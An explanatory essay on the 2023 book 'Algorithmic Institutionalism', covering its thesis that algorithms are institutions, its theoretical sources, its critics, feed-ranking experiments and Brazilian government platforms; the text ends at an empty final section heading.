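# "Algorithmic Institutionalism" by Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, Fernando Filgueiras and Virgílio Almeida

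## What is the book, who wrote it and how has it been received?

*Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2023) is a short work of political theory by two Brazilian political scientists, Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras, and a Brazilian computer scientist, Virgílio Almeida. They argue that algorithms are institutions because they set rules that shape what people can do, with consequences for whole societies. They conclude that democracies need to democratise algorithms, as they have democratised other complex institutions in the past.

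An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for solving a problem or reaching a goal, such as the steps of long division. The book deals mostly with algorithms that computers run to make or guide decisions about people, such as which posts a user sees or which public services a citizen can get. In the *Introduction*, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2023) take for granted that algorithms are changing existing institutions. They go further and claim that algorithms "can, themselves, be conceived of as institutions" to the extent that they frame the settings in which people interact and encourage or constrain what people do there.

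Oxford University Press released *Algorithmic Institutionalism: The Changing Rules of Social and Political Life* as an e-book in November 2023 and as a 192-page hardback on 12 December. Some reviewers give the year as 2024.

The book has an introduction and seven chapters. The title of chapter 1, "Algorithms as Institutions", is also the book's thesis. Chapter 2, "Reading Contemporary Issues via the Lens of Algorithmic Institutionalism", leads towards the case studies in chapters 3 to 5. Chapter 3, "Algorithmic Recommenders", covers systems that select and order content, products or people for a user. Chapter 4, "Redesigning Governments Through Algorithmic Systems", is about what the authors call platformisation, the reorganisation of public services around shared digital platforms, data and automated decisions. Chapter 5, "Security in Algorithmic Times", covers policing and public security.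 Chapter 6, "Algorithms and Politics: From an Epistocratic View to a Democratic Approach", contains the argument about democracy, which it contrasts with epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Chapter 7, "Final Remarks: A Needed Agenda", is a short conclusion. This is the publisher's order, but summaries of the book often list the cases in reverse, from security to recommenders, as *Algorithmic Institutions* (PublicaABCP, 2025) does.

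### The authors

Mendonça teaches political science at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and coordinates Margem, a research group on democracy and justice. He works on democratic theory, particularly deliberative democracy, a family of theories that base a decision's legitimacy on public reasoning among citizens and not on vote counts alone. The book's concern with who has the right to make decisions and who must answer for them comes from that field.

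Filgueiras contributes expertise in public policy. He teaches at the Federal University of Goiás and at Brazil's National School of Public Administration, which trains civil servants. He has also directed research and graduate studies at the National School. He is also affiliated with the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, which studies how groups make and keep rules.

Almeida, an emeritus professor of computer science at Minas Gerais and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has also governed some of the technology that the book describes. He was Brazil's national secretary for information technology policies from 2011 to 2015, and from 2011 to 2016 he chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which is made up of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. In 2014 he chaired NETmundial, a global conference in São Paulo on the future of internet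 governance that brought together the same kinds of participants. That experience probably helps explain why the authors prefer shared oversight to pure state control or self-regulation by companies.

In a 2024 interview for the Fulbrighter Network's *Snapshots* series, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida said they combined their fields because nobody can fully understand the social and political effects of algorithms from within one discipline.

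### What social scientists mean by an institution

Social scientists usually use "institution" to mean rules, whereas in ordinary speech the word often means a building with people in it, such as a hospital or a bank. The political scientists March and Olsen (2005), in *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"*, define an institution as "a relatively enduring collection of rules and organized practices". These rules depend on shared meanings and resources, and they outlast particular individuals, their preferences and many changes in the outside world.

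A public library fits the definition. Readers may borrow a limited number of books, must return them within three weeks and should keep their voices down. These rules stay in place as staff and readers come and go. The building, the shelves and the budget are the resources. The meaning is the idea that the books belong to everyone, which is why a reader with an overdue novel may feel slightly guilty. The rules also treat people differently according to their position, since only librarians can waive fines. March and Olsen call the usual motive for following such rules a "logic of appropriateness". People ask what someone in their position ought to do in the situation, and do not always stop to calculate what they stand to lose.

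March and Olsen's claim that institutions have a "partly autonomous role in political life" also matters a great deal for the book. They illustrate it with the political scientist Nelson Polsby's distinction between two kinds of legislature. Some legislatures are arenas, where outside forces settle the result and an observer can explain it without knowing anything about committees or rules of procedure. Others transform what comes into them, so their internal rules explain much of what comes out. Similarly, if a ranking algorithm merely passed on the wishes of the company that owns it, a political scientist could ignore the algorithm and study the company. Calling the algorithm an institution therefore implies that its own rules affect the result.

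March and Olsen's 1984 article gave the "new institutionalism" its name. They argued against colleagues who explained politics as a reflection of society, or as the sum of what self-interested individuals do. The label now covers a family of theories. In a 1998 book, B. Guy Peters counted seven, including March and Olsen's own "normative" version. Four other or overlapping strands come up most often, and the library example will show how they differ.

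- **Rational-choice institutionalism** starts from individuals who pursue their own interests and treats institutions as the rules of the game, which alter the costs and rewards of each move. The reader returns the book because the fine is more trouble than the walk.
- **Historical institutionalism** stresses how early choices persist and make later changes of course costly, an effect known as path dependence. The three-week loan might date from the days of the rubber stamp and survive because the catalogue, the fines and everyone's habits grew up around it.
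- **Sociological institutionalism**, as Schneiberg and Clemens describe it, treats actors themselves as products of their culture, who follow the scripts and the taken-for-granted ways of organising that they find around them. A new library gets a front desk and a hush because that is what people think a library is.
- **Discursive institutionalism**, a term that the political scientist Vivien Schmidt made current, explains stability and change by ideas and by the arguments people have about them. Campaigners who persuade a town that library fines are a tax on the poor may get rid of them without anyone's interests having shifted.

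Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida cite works from many fields, including the economist Douglass North on institutions and growth, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell on why organisations come to resemble one another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding text of game theory, and Michel Foucault's history of the prison. This breadth suits a subject that runs from film recommendations to policing. But the theories they draw on give rival explanations of why people follow rules, and it may be hard to rule anything out with a framework that admits all of them.

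### Where the idea came from

The idea that computer code governs people is more than twenty years older than the book. In an April 1999 column, *The Code Is the Law*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the architecture of the internet does as much as legislation to protect or destroy freedom online, and that the public only sometimes notices. There was little protest in 1995 when Netscape gave its browser the ability to store cookies, small files that make it easier to track people, but there was uproar in early 1999 when Intel announced a chip with a built-in digital identifier. In a January 2000 essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig compared code to earlier threats to liberty. The American founders feared the federal government, John Stuart Mill feared social norms, and many twentieth-century progressives worried about the market.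 Lessig warned that people who think of freedom only as freedom from government will not see that code also regulates them.

Lessig wrote about law and regulation, and scholars of media and communication brought in institutional theory. In *Technologies as Institutions* (2012), Katzenbach argued that a technology's design helps and hinders behaviour much as other institutions do, and that people contest that design politically, as in disputes over net neutrality, copyright and website blocking. A year later Philip Napoli, an American media scholar, circulated a working paper whose title already contained the thesis, *The Algorithm as Institution* (2013). The journal version, *Automated media* (2014), presented institutional theory as a useful framework for studying the role of algorithms in media systems.

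According to the website Metaviews (2016), Napoli used the sociologist Ronald Jepperson's broad definition of institutions, which includes informal routines and norms. Algorithms qualify because they both enable and limit what audiences and media companies do and think. They sort an unmanageable supply of material for audiences, and they help companies by predicting demand and sometimes writing the content. On this view, a newsroom that commissions stories according to what is trending has let an algorithm change its working rules.

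Natascha Just and Michael Latzer of the University of Zurich went further in *Governance by Algorithms* (2016), explicitly describing algorithms as institutions, meaning norms and rules that restrict some activities and make room for others. They also saw algorithms as actors, and software and society as co-evolving: developers design software, users change it and are changed by it, and society in turn influences both. Their typology, based on a survey of more than 80 internet services, included recommender systems and predictive policing, so it already covered two of the book's three areas of application. Caplan and boyd's *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018) then used institutional theory to explain how Facebook's algorithms could make organisations across an industry more alike.

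The three Brazilian authors joined this discussion together in 2022 with "Algorithms and Institutions: How Social Sciences Can Contribute to Governance of Algorithms", an article in *IEEE Internet Computing*, a magazine for computing professionals. They pursue the same programme at length in the book.

Oxford University Press advertises the book as "the first book to conceive algorithms as institutions". That may well be true, since the works by Katzenbach, Napoli, and Just and Latzer are articles, a chapter and a working paper, and Lessig's book-length treatment of the subject concerned code as a regulator. The idea itself, however, had appeared about ten years earlier.

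*Algorithmic Institutionalism* mainly extends earlier work to new areas. Napoli wrote about media, and Just and Latzer about internet services; Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida apply the argument to public administration and policing, where people often cannot switch to another provider. They also ask what would make an algorithm's power legitimate, a question from democratic theory that the earlier writers had largely left alone. The reviewer for *Choice*, an American magazine that advises academic libraries, highlighted their suggestion that the study of algorithms could reshape institutional theory, as well as being reshaped by it.

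### Reception

The book has received few published responses, mostly Brazilian and mostly favourable. The *Choice* notice ends with "Recommended". Edesio Fernandes, a legal scholar who teaches at the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy in Massachusetts, published a longer review on the website Tech Policy Press on 23 May 2024. *Book Review: Algorithmic Institutionalism* (Fernandes, 2024) calls the book excellent and agrees that algorithms should be democratised. The review is warm but not very searching. It spends nine of its fourteen paragraphs on the troubles of global democracy before mentioning the book, and raises no objection to the book's thesis. The publisher now prints a version of the review's closing sentence as an endorsement.

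In the same year the book won the Victor Nunes Leal Prize of the Brazilian Political Science Association (ABCP). The prize is the strongest sign of the book's standing in the authors' own discipline, though the competition is national. ABCP's *Prêmio Vitor Nunes Leal* (2026), the call for the 2024–26 round, limits entry to books by the association's paid-up members.

The most sustained criticism also comes from Brazil. In late 2024 Paola Cantarini, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of São Paulo, published *Algocracy, Algorithmic Institutionalism, Digital Rationality and Risks to Democracy*. The article discusses the book from what Cantarini calls an interdisciplinary and "decolonial" standpoint, and criticises both the idea of algorithms as institutions and the plan to democratise them.

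Academic politics journals outside Brazil have paid the book little attention, although it argues that political scientists should change how they study institutions. The exception is *Constellations*, a journal of critical and democratic theory, which in 2025 reviewed it together with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It*. According to Coeckelbergh's list of notices, the reviewer was G. Billesbach.

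The authors have continued to develop the idea, turning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in a piece for Tech Policy Press, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026) summarises. They argue that such agents are both institutions and actors, and that this makes them hard to govern under older models.

Ubu Editora publishes a Brazilian edition, *Política dos algoritmos: Instituições e as transformações da vida social*, which has 320 pages and costs R$ 89.90. The Oxford hardback has a list price of $90. Fabio Kon, a professor of computer science at the University of São Paulo, reviewed the Brazilian edition in June 2026 for *Pesquisa FAPESP* (2026), the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation. His review opens with a story about Ada's first date with Alan, whom she met on Tinder. She asks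 ChatGPT what kind of restaurant to choose, uses Maps to find one, and decides not to walk there through dark streets full of facial-recognition cameras. She takes an Uber instead, which is strangely expensive that night.

Kon remarks that readers already knew algorithms were transforming social life, but values the book's case for treating them as institutions. It avoids two lazy views of an algorithm, as a creature with a will of its own or as a neutral tool. Kon is a computer scientist, so this praise is useful evidence that the argument makes sense to people who build such systems. Kon calls the framework consistent and the book essential reading but, like Fernandes, does not question whether "institution" is the right word.

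## In what sense are algorithms institutions?

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida's argument that algorithms are institutions runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions are rules that people make, formally or informally, and that frame behaviour with consequences for whole groups.
2. People also make algorithmic systems, meaning algorithms together with the data, people and organisations through which they operate.
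3. Many algorithmic systems frame behaviour with collective consequences, because they assign permissions, obligations, meanings and resources.
4. Therefore these systems are institutions, and do not merely change the institutions that already exist.

Shift-planning software is a good test case. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2025) take the example from the writer Cathy O'Neil in *Algoritmos, desidentificação e infrapolítica da resistência*, an article on how people resist algorithms. The software matches staff to demand that changes by the hour, so employees get irregular and unpredictable schedules. Under such a schedule, a cashier may stay at home on Tuesday but must come in on Saturday. The software distributes a resource, paid hours, and probably also changes managers' idea of a good worker to someone available at short notice. As a result, the workforce as a whole struggles to arrange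 childcare or second jobs.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, where the difficulty is the word "rules". Code instructs a computer, whereas institutional rules govern people. The cashier neither reads the scheduling code nor carries it out, so the argument works only if instructions for a machine become rules for people. In her case they clearly do, since she may lose her job if she ignores the roster. The argument is weaker where a program only makes a prediction and a manager decides what to do with it.

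Some algorithms are clearly not institutions, such as those that put names in alphabetical order or turn colour pictures black and white, which Fabio Kon mentions in his review for Pesquisa FAPESP. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida allow for this when they write in the 2025 article that algorithms work as institutions "in many circumstances", which is more cautious than the slogan that algorithms are institutions. The defensible thesis is that some systems, when in use, are institutions to varying degrees.

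The conclusion also depends on the idea, familiar from March and Olsen, that an institution's own rules affect outcomes. Two shops might operate under the same labour law and have owners equally keen to save on wages, but one shop's software publishes the roster two weeks ahead and the other's the night before. Their employees would lead quite different lives, and neither the law nor the owners' motives would explain the difference.

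### Nesting and the four dichotomies

The scheduling program runs inside a company with its own rules about lateness and sick leave, and the company operates under labour law. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida call such arrangements nested institutions. A platform is a broad institution that contains narrower algorithmic ones, and each layer needs its own form of governance. Slides from a lecture Almeida gave in March 2024 show three tiers, with global institutions at the top, national ones below them and algorithmic ones at the bottom.

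The idea of nesting helps us avoid blaming the code for everything. If the law required two weeks' notice of shifts, the software would have to comply, so a campaigner might do better to lobby parliament than to argue with programmers. But nesting also makes the thesis harder to test, because a defender can always attribute an awkward result to a different layer. Testing it requires comparisons like the one between the two shops, where one layer varies and the others stay the same.

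The authors also hope that the concept of an institution will free them from four dichotomies:

- **Animism and instrumentalism.** An institution is neither a creature with a will nor a neutral tool. A tax code has no mind, yet it can have effects that none of its drafters wanted.
- **Structure and agency.** The software limits what the cashier can do, but people wrote it and can rewrite it, and managers act through it.
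- **Collective and individual.** A navigation app advises one driver at a time. When thousands of drivers take the advice, the traffic of a whole city changes.
- **Determinism and novelty.** Systems that learn from old data tend to repeat the past. Yet, as Mendonça and colleagues point out, machine learning also takes routes that its designers could not fully foresee, although they remain logically comprehensible.

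*Algorithmic Institutionalism* offers six dimensions for finding out how much structure and how much agency a given system has. Social theorists have described many things as both structure and agency, but the description is useful only with such a method.

### The six dimensions

**Design** comes first in Almeida's slides. The researcher asks who built a system, what problem they wanted to solve and whose values went into it. The closest strand of theory is rational-choice institutionalism, which treats institutions as solutions to problems of cooperation. The 2025 article gives an example from American health care. Some hospitals used a system from Optum to decide which patients should get additional help. It treated past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the system underestimated how ill they were, and they had to be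 sicker than white patients to get the extra care. The choice of what to measure caused this harm without anyone having to write a racist rule.

Studying a system's **history** means finding out when it was unusually open to change and which early choices now make it hard to change. This approach comes from historical institutionalism, where the open periods are called critical junctures and the lasting effect of early choices is called path dependence. In an example from the book, reported by Cantarini, regulators have added layers of control to social media, but hate speech and disinformation persist because they are tied to the business model on which the companies built their algorithms. Systems that learn from data are also shaped by the history in that data. If an employer's software treats a bad credit score as a sign of irresponsibility, an applicant in debt stays unemployed, and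 the debt gets worse.

Under **rules and norms**, the researcher asks what behaviour a system permits, demands or discourages, and how this affects society as a whole. The main source is March and Olsen's normative institutionalism. According to the publisher's description of the book, algorithms can allow an action, hinder it, facilitate it or make it impossible. The power to make an action impossible distinguishes them from most older institutions. A motorist can break a speed limit and pay the fine, but a speed limiter prevents the car from going too fast. Gritsenko and Wood, who use speeding as one of their cases in *Algorithmic governance*, call this design-based governance, in which designers exercise power in advance by arranging the available choices. They find that it raises efficiency and leaves the officials in charge less discretion.

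The discussion of **power** draws on the widest range of theory. According to Cantarini, it covers Thomas Hobbes, Max Weber, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, Steven Lukes and Michel Foucault, among others. The idea of power broadens as the discussion proceeds.

*Algorithmic Institutionalism* starts its account of power with coercion. People obey Hobbes's sovereign because they are afraid to refuse, and Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. A delivery platform that locks a courier out of his account has this kind of power. The book connects the Hobbesian view with algocracy, A. Aneesh's term for rule by algorithms.

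Bachrach and Baratz noticed that powerful people can prevent an argument, rather than having to win it, by controlling the agenda, meaning which issues come up for decision. A complaints system with no category for a certain complaint has this effect, and so does a news feed that buries a topic. Lukes went further and argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise.

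Lukes still assumed that people have real interests, which power hides from them. Foucault dropped that assumption. He saw power as a network running through all of society that produces knowledge, habits, desires and even kinds of person, so there is no untouched self for it to distort. Mendonça and colleagues apply this idea to profiling. To suggest a partner or pick an employee, a system has to estimate who someone is, and the estimate then influences that person. For example, a dating service proposes people similar to those a user liked before. The user meets mostly such people and has fewer chances to discover a different taste, even though nobody has forbidden other choices.

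Foucault's account fits profiling well, but it makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The authors seem aware of this problem. In the 2025 article they refer to the power of algorithms, then add in brackets that it belongs more precisely to the actors who benefit from them. That comes close to the instrumentalism they want to escape. They could reply that an institution may favour certain people without being their tool, as inheritance law favours the children of the rich even though they don't control it. This is a good reply, but it means that a researcher has to show in each case how far the owners control the system.

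**Gaming** means bending an algorithm's rules to gain an advantage that its designers did not intend. Studying it involves asking what people know or guess about the rules and how they use that knowledge. Game theory and rational-choice institutionalism provide the natural background because both study how players adapt to rules. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google's system registered a traffic jam that did not exist. Some Chinese delivery workers have faked orders to improve their standing with the platforms, or jointly refused jobs until the price went up. The 2025 article interprets such tricks through the political scientist James Scott's work on the hidden resistance of slaves and colonised peoples. It adds that resistance is not always just or democratic.

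The last dimension is **discourse**, the subject of discursive institutionalism. Here the researcher asks what position an algorithm expresses and how people argue about it. According to Cantarini, *Algorithmic Institutionalism* studies the public debates around algorithms and also describes algorithms themselves as texts, and even as arguments addressed to other actors. Cantarini doubts this description. Drawing on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, she replies that artificial intelligence calculates but does not justify. She has a point, since a loan applicant can answer a bank clerk's reasons but not a bare credit score. Her criticism doesn't apply to the claim about public debate, because people do argue about algorithms and sometimes change them as a result.

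### Cantarini's objections

Cantarini grants that the thesis has robust theoretical foundations, but questions whether "institution" is the right word for algorithms. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida do not appear to have replied to her directly, so the answers below come from their other texts. Some of these answers need further argument.

#### Do learning systems change too often?

March and Olsen define institutions as relatively enduring, but Cantarini points out that systems based on machine learning and human feedback are unstable and vary in their outputs. Almeida accepts that they vary. In *Virgílio Almeida*, an interview he gave to Pesquisa FAPESP while he, Mendonça and Filgueiras were writing the book, he explained that algorithms are difficult to make fair and transparent because they consist of complex code and constantly changing data, and most vary with what they learn.

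The account of path dependence in "Algorithmic Institutionalism" suggests that an algorithm can remain the same institution while its outputs change. The outputs may change every minute while the goal, the type of data and the business model stay the same for years. Similarly, a court remains the same court even though it delivers different judgments every day. Even if the Optum system had updated its estimates nightly, it would still have used spending as a measure of need.

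This answer mostly succeeds, but it applies much less to the algorithm in the narrow sense than to the system around the code, including the company's aims, which lasts longer. The objection still holds where a developer replaces the goal itself every few months.

#### Can people internalise rules they do not know about?

Cantarini compares algorithms with marriage, the Church and the law, which influence people who have learned and accepted their values. She asks how anyone could learn the values of a system that is opaque or that they do not know exists. Mendonça and colleagues concede much of this, writing that few people are aware of the consequences of automation and that ordinary citizens often do not perceive how algorithms work.

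They could reply in two ways. The first is that people are rarely conscious of how older institutions shape them either. That is true, but a churchgoer who has never thought about the Church's influence still knows that the Church exists. The better reply is that people game algorithms. Delivery workers who fake orders, or Palestinians who post a watermelon emoji in place of their flag to get past automated moderation, have learned a good deal about the rules without seeing any code.

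So the objection holds for hidden systems but not for those that people deal with every day. Someone who is denied a loan because of a score she has never heard of is subject to a norm but isn't following it. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida could reply that the bank's staff have internalised the rule instead, because they treat the score as the proper basis for a decision. The scoring system would then be an institution for the staff but only a constraint for her. That seems right, but it is more complicated than saying that algorithms are institutions.

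#### Is it institutionalisation in progress?

Cantarini suggests that algorithms may be more accurately described as undergoing institutionalisation than as finished institutions. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida came close to saying this when they called algorithms "emerging institutions" in their interview with the Fulbrighter Network. The abstract of Almeida's lecture, in TU Wien's *Virgilio Almeida* (2024), uses the same phrase.

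"Emerging" can mean either that a new type of institution has appeared or that something is on its way to becoming one. On the second reading, Cantarini agrees with *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, and her objection succeeds against the bolder statements of its thesis. The objection does little damage to the theory, since the six dimensions can also be applied to a half-formed institution. Neither side has a criterion for when the process is complete. One could ask whether a system survives a change of managers and suppliers, and whether people regard its decisions as the normal way of doing things. A scoring system that a bank has used for twenty years might meet both conditions, while a pilot project would not.

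#### Are institutions worth defending?

Cantarini asks how the word "institution" can cover systems that threaten fundamental rights, if institutions make social life possible and therefore deserve protection. This is the weakest of the four objections. Mendonça and colleagues define institutions by how they affect behaviour, for better or worse. Slavery was an institution in the sense social scientists use, and they draw on Scott's work about resistance to it. Their call to democratise algorithms would make no sense if calling something an institution implied approval. Cantarini says that the answer depends on the definition. She is right, at most, that in everyday speech the word may give a commercial product undeserved respectability.

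### The rival view: the institution is the whole activity

In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Andrew Balch (2024) of the University of Virginia also sees a new social institution, but a different one. He calls it "Algorithmic Activity", meaning the ways people research, develop, train and deploy algorithms in society. It counts as an institution because it gives people a normative framework and reproduces itself. Society shapes algorithms through data and design, and is shaped by their results. Balch thinks Algorithmic Activity differs from the family, the school or the state because it is opaque, efficient and able to act on people with little human intervention.

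He chooses the larger unit because, in his view, efforts to make individual algorithms fairer or more transparent have largely failed by leaving the surrounding power structure alone. He borrows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between state power, economic power and social power (the capacity to get people to cooperate voluntarily), and argues that economic power dominates. The largest technology companies own the best hardware, fund much of the research and maintain or finance even the main free software libraries for machine learning.

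Balch's version better answers Cantarini's worry about instability, because the industry's ways of funding, building and selling models last longer than the models themselves. It is also easier to say who has internalised the norms, namely the engineers, investors and customers. But it covers too much. The two shops with different rosters belong to the same Algorithmic Activity, and so do a harmful hospital system and its corrected successor. Someone who wants to know why one group of patients gets less care has to look at the particular rule.

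The two views overlap, since Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida also include data, people and organisations in an algorithmic system. They could use nesting to treat the activity Balch describes as one of the outer layers. The two views still differ on where change has to happen. If Balch is right, improving a rule inside a system will achieve little while the same companies control that system.

### What the word explains

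A plainer word than "institution" might do. Cantarini observes that many researchers had already traced algorithmic bias to skewed data and homogeneous technical teams without using institutional theory. Gritsenko and Wood can also describe how design narrows people's choices without calling the algorithm an institution.

The term "institution" covers rules, resources and shared meanings, and the Optum case involves all three. The rule was that spending stands for need, and it could be corrected quickly. But to explain why hospitals relied on it, one also has to consider the available records, the money at stake and the belief that a calculation is more objective than a doctor's judgment. A researcher who treats the algorithm as an institution would therefore expect that correcting the formula may not be enough.

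The term "technology" covers what the system can do, but not why people obey it. The cashier turns up on Saturday because her employer treats the roster as binding. Without that backing, the same software would produce only a suggested roster. The term "organisation" directs attention to the hospital or the shop. But several hospitals applied the same measure of need, which they had bought rather than devised, so studying any one hospital's management would not reveal where the pattern came from.

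Treating algorithms as institutions therefore has a real but modest benefit. It has led to few findings that other researchers missed, but it connects questions about design, history, obedience and resistance that different disciplines usually ask separately. It also gives researchers a reason to ask who gave an algorithm the right to decide, which people seldom ask about a product.

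## What does the framework show about recommenders, government and security?

Of the book's three cases, recommenders have the best evidence. The evidence is probably strongest for Facebook's news feed because of leaked documents and large experiments. Almeida gives examples for most of the six dimensions in his 2024 lecture slides. The detail about Facebook comes from journalists and human rights researchers.

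### A recommender in six dimensions

**Design.** A feed solves a real problem, since nobody could read everything that friends, groups and newspapers post in a day. Almeida accepts that people could hardly find relevant content without such tools. But companies also design them to compete for attention, which they sell to advertisers, and they monitor users' behaviour for that purpose. For each post, Facebook's system estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it. In simplified form, it then calculates:

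score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The probabilities are predictions about the user, and the company decides how to weight them. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that from 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like.

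**History.** By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, but the company did not cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero until September 2020. The feed also uses data on a user's past behavior to predict what she will do next.

Almeida uses dating apps to illustrate rules and norms. On Tinder either person could write first, while on Bumble only women could start a conversation. Bumble's rule made men wait, and it shifted the work of opening a conversation, and the risk of being ignored, to women. People choose which app to join, so any difference in behaviour between the two may come from who joins rather than from the rule.

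Almeida calls such rules informal, which seems wrong for a rule that the app enforces by disabling the message box. The first-message rule also only controls who may write first. It doesn't recommend anyone, because a separate ranking system decides whose profile appears. The example does show how quickly a company can revise a custom. At the end of April 2024, weeks after the lecture, Bumble loosened the rule by letting women set a standing question that their matches could answer.

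**Power.** Recommenders determine what is visible and so, in Almeida's account, set the conditions in which people form preferences. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes an internal document from Meta, Facebook's owner, about a video featuring U Wirathu, a monk in Myanmar known for his hostility to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the platform suggests a video to someone who has just watched another. Most viewers had not searched for the monk, so the platform had power over the agenda, though view counts don't measure what the viewers came to believe.

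Users game feeds to gain visibility, avoid censorship or inflate a reputation. Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times in 2018 that members of Myanmar's military had set up Facebook pages about pop stars and other celebrities, built large audiences, and then used the pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Gaming explains only part of the disinformation and extremist content that Almeida attributes to it. The extra weight for angry reactions rewarded inflammatory posts even when nobody was cheating, so a researcher who looks only for gaming will understate the designers' responsibility.

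Almeida places Amnesty's findings under **discourse**. In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Amnesty concluded that Meta's algorithms and business model had substantially contributed to the harm by promoting hateful content. These findings seem to belong under design and power, but the argument that followed does belong under discourse. Facebook had conceded in 2018 that it did too little to stop others from using its platform to incite violence, a concession that treats the platform as a misused tool. Amnesty argued that the platform's own ranking made matters worse.

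Analysing the feed along all six dimensions also shows more clearly who can contest it. A user can hide a post, complain or close her account. None of this would have helped the Rohingya much, because the feeds that endangered them belonged to other people. Refugees later asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in their camp, and the company refused, saying it does not directly engage in philanthropy.

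### Do feeds change what people think?

According to Cantarini, the book claims more generally that social media algorithms influence preferences in everything from elections to romance, and that some have steered users towards extreme content and so contributed to polarisation. Researchers can test this in field experiments by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and leaving other feeds alone.

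Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. Just over half of what the median Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months the researchers reduced such content for some of the 23,377 users in the experiment, to about 36% of the feed, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight preregistered attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

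Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida have cited this experiment as evidence that most of what Facebook users see matches their preferences, but they did not discuss the second half of the paper's title.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run without the company's help, that changed which kinds of post people saw, whereas Nyhan and colleagues had changed the mix of sources. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, becoming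 warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some current issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Neither their party identification nor their hostility to the other side changed significantly.

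Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This is a small, well-measured case of path dependence. The study also resembles the comparison an institutionalist needs, since the company and its owner were the same for everyone and only the ranking rule differed.

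Together, the three experiments provide stronger evidence that feeds can shape preferences than that they polarise people. Whether a feed makes people more hostile seems to depend on what it promotes. The effects were modest, and experiments of ten days or seven weeks are too short to measure what happens over years.

However, Mendonça and colleagues are concerned with collective consequences, which experiments on individuals can miss. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had heard complaints from European political parties about a 2018 change to the feed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. If parties campaign differently, politics changes for everyone, including people in an experiment's control group and people who never use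 Facebook, so comparing two groups of users would not reveal the effect.

Neither the null result from 2020 nor the positive results from X settles whether the book's claim about collective consequences is right. Supporting that claim would require evidence about whole groups, such as how parties or newspapers behave before and after a ranking change. The Polish example is evidence of that kind, but it relies on one team's estimate of its own behaviour.

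### Government platforms

The book's chapter on government covers how algorithmic systems allocate resources and shape policy. According to Cantarini, the book also discusses China's Social Credit System and too readily equates it with platforms that companies use for lending or hiring. This criticism is fair in one important respect, because a citizen can't switch governments the way a rejected borrower can try another bank.

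Brazil offers a more ordinary example, though it does not come from Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida. Pensioners there periodically have to prove that they are still alive. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, a 2024 chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes how two public technology companies, Serpro and Dataprev, use facial recognition for this proof and to confirm the identity of people who receive social security. The system determines whether a face matches a record, and the payment may depend on the result. Pensioners therefore have to learn how to pass a facial check, either in addition to dealing with a clerk or instead of it.

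When government offices share data, an error in one office's records can affect how another treats a citizen. In 2020, Dataprev checked applications for emergency pandemic aid against government databases, and some people missed out on the aid because a record still listed them in a job they had left. A 2019 federal decree had made such checks easier by allowing the government to unify 51 databases and create two new ones, which included biometric data.

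Citizens do have ways to object. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to a review of automated decisions that affect their interests, although they can use it only if they know a computer made the decision. Opponents of the 2019 decree also challenged it in the constitutional court, which set conditions for sharing data and gave the government sixty days to open the committee in charge to other democratic institutions.

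The idea of nested institutions is useful here. A pensioner whom a facial recognition system fails to match needs someone to correct her case, but a rule about who may combine databases affects everyone, and people need to contest it in a court or legislature. The pensioner has more legal rights than a Facebook user but much less chance of leaving the system.

### Police facial recognition in Brazil

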